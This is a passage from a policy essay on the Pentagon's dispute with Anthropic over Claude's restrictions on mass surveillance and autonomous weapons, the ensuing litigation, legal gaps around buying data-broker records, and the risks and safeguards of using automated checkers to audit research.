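The department had used a special version of Claude since March 2025, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei objected to mass surveillance in general, and the company also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

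At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other suppliers and that none would ever have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either use an emergency law to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions or declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage or spy on the military.

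Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) covers the litigation that followed.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The company sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws.

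In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had not first given it a chance to respond. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, 2–1. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers.

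The California ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

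Supporters of the Pentagon reasonably point out that elected officials, unlike a company's chief executive, answer to voters. In a statement for the America First Policy Institute, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a critical tool.

The contract would have given the public only modest protection in any case. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its terms and could not directly see how the department used Claude. If Hegseth was right that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, the department could have used one of their models for anything Anthropic refused.

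### Records that the government can buy

Parnell and Amodei may both be right, because they seem to mean different things by mass surveillance. Recording everyone's phone calls without a warrant would be illegal, but buying records about millions of people is often legal.

The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people lose most of that protection for records they give to a company, such as a bank. It made an exception in 2018 in *Carpenter v. United States*, deciding that the police need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. Government lawyers have read that decision as covering records that the state demands, and argue that it needs no warrant to buy records because the seller is willing.

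A 1986 law also generally stops phone and internet companies from handing customers' records to the government without a legal order. But it doesn't cover most data brokers, which buy and resell information from apps and advertisers. A weather app can sell its users' locations to a broker, and the broker can sell them to an agency that would have needed a warrant to get similar records from the phone company.

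Brokers often leave out names, but a phone's locations at night and during the workday are usually enough to identify its owner.

The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop such purchases, but the Senate did not. Defenders of the practice argue that a ban would deny the police information that any company can buy, but the police, unlike companies, can arrest people.

How far agencies go with this is disputed. Matthew Guariglia, who studies police surveillance, says they can already copy the whole internet, combine records from different branches of government and buy more from brokers, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). Owen Daniels of Georgetown University thinks it unlikely that the Pentagon wanted Claude for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what a contract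 would permit, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance.

### What uniform checking could gain

The case for institutional checking is strong in medicine. Joachim Boldt, a German anesthesiologist, published many trials of a starch solution that doctors gave to patients who had lost blood or fluid. Journals later retracted much of his work over misconduct. A 2013 review of trials in critically ill patients found a significant increase in deaths among those given the solution once it excluded seven of Boldt's trials. A hospital or funder that routinely checked trial data might have caught him years earlier.

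Most misconduct investigations start with a complaint, so who gets investigated depends on who has enemies, who is famous and whose assistants dare to report them. An audit that applies the same test to everyone could be fairer to junior researchers and harder for powerful ones to avoid.

A test can treat people unequally even when everyone takes the same one. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the essays as AI-written, but they made few such mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. AI fact-checkers do a different job, but they could also raise more false alarms about some fields or people than others.

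A flag also does more harm when nobody confirms it. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used software to look for fraud in unemployment claims, and often accused people without having an employee look at the case. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these accusations and found that 93 percent were wrong. By then it had taken money from some people's wages and tax refunds.

The person accused has to do the work of settling a flag. This can be harder for a 15-year-old paper than for a new draft, because they may have to find lost data and a former student who has left science. An $18 audit can therefore take them weeks to answer.

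### Avoiding contentious subjects

People may also change what they study if they expect someone to check it. The best measurements of this come from 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance. Jonathon Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the revelations, and found a drop of a fifth or more. Reading about terrorism is legal, so the drop suggests that people avoided the subject to stay out of trouble. But the Boston Marathon bombing that April had probably raised interest in the subject for a while, so some of the drop may have been that interest fading.

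In a survey the same year by PEN America, a free speech organization for writers, 16 percent of respondents said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. The respondents were members who chose to take part, and members of such a group may worry about surveillance more than most writers.

Neither study concerns AI or researchers. The NEH cancellations could be used to measure the effect on scholars. If scholars learned to avoid words like "tribal," the use of those words should have fallen more in applications to the NEH than in applications to private foundations since April 2025. The comparison would count scholars who changed only their wording along with those who changed their subject, so someone would have to read a sample of the proposals to tell the two groups apart.

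### Rules that separate correction from policing

An institution could use a checker to correct errors without making it a tool for punishment if it followed four rules. It would publish the checker's error rate, have a person confirm each flag before anyone faces consequences, let the accused reply, and use the results only for the purpose it had announced. Parts of all four rules exist in law, but few people have all four protections.

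The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to state how accurate those systems are. High-risk systems include some that authorities use to assess visa applications and some that employers use to evaluate staff. The requirement is still being phased in, and makers must give the information to the institution using the system, so the person being checked may never see it.

**Human confirmation** has a longer history. Under a 1988 American law, a federal agency that finds a discrepancy by comparing computer records must generally verify it independently and notify the person before cutting off a benefit. That rule would have stopped most of what Michigan did, but the law covers mainly federal benefits and payrolls and protects only citizens and permanent residents. The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a computer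 makes alone. Neither rule would clearly have helped the humanities scholars, because two people approved the NEH lists. A useful rule would require that the person who confirms a flag has read the work and has the power to reject the flag.

American rules on research misconduct come closest to a full right of reply. In research funded by the Public Health Service, including the National Institutes of Health, an institution must let accused researchers comment on the evidence before it reaches a finding. It must also show that they acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and honest error does not count as misconduct. A checker that finds a wrong number can seldom show why it is wrong. The NEH, in contrast, told grantees in its letters that the usual notification process was "not possible." The two courts in the Anthropic cases disagreed about whether the government had owed the company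 a chance to respond.

In Europe, the GDPR generally stops organizations from collecting personal data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records that federal agencies may keep about how people exercise their First Amendment rights. It makes an exception for authorized law enforcement and, like the 1988 law, does not cover visa holders.

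None of these rules helps people who don't know that an institution has used a checker. In the NEH case, the government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record, and none mentioned AI. ChatGPT's role emerged only after McMahon ordered the government to produce the rest, about 3,700 more documents. Few people flagged by a checker can afford to sue to find out, so for these rules to help them, an institution would also have to tell them which tool it used, what it asked and what output it got.
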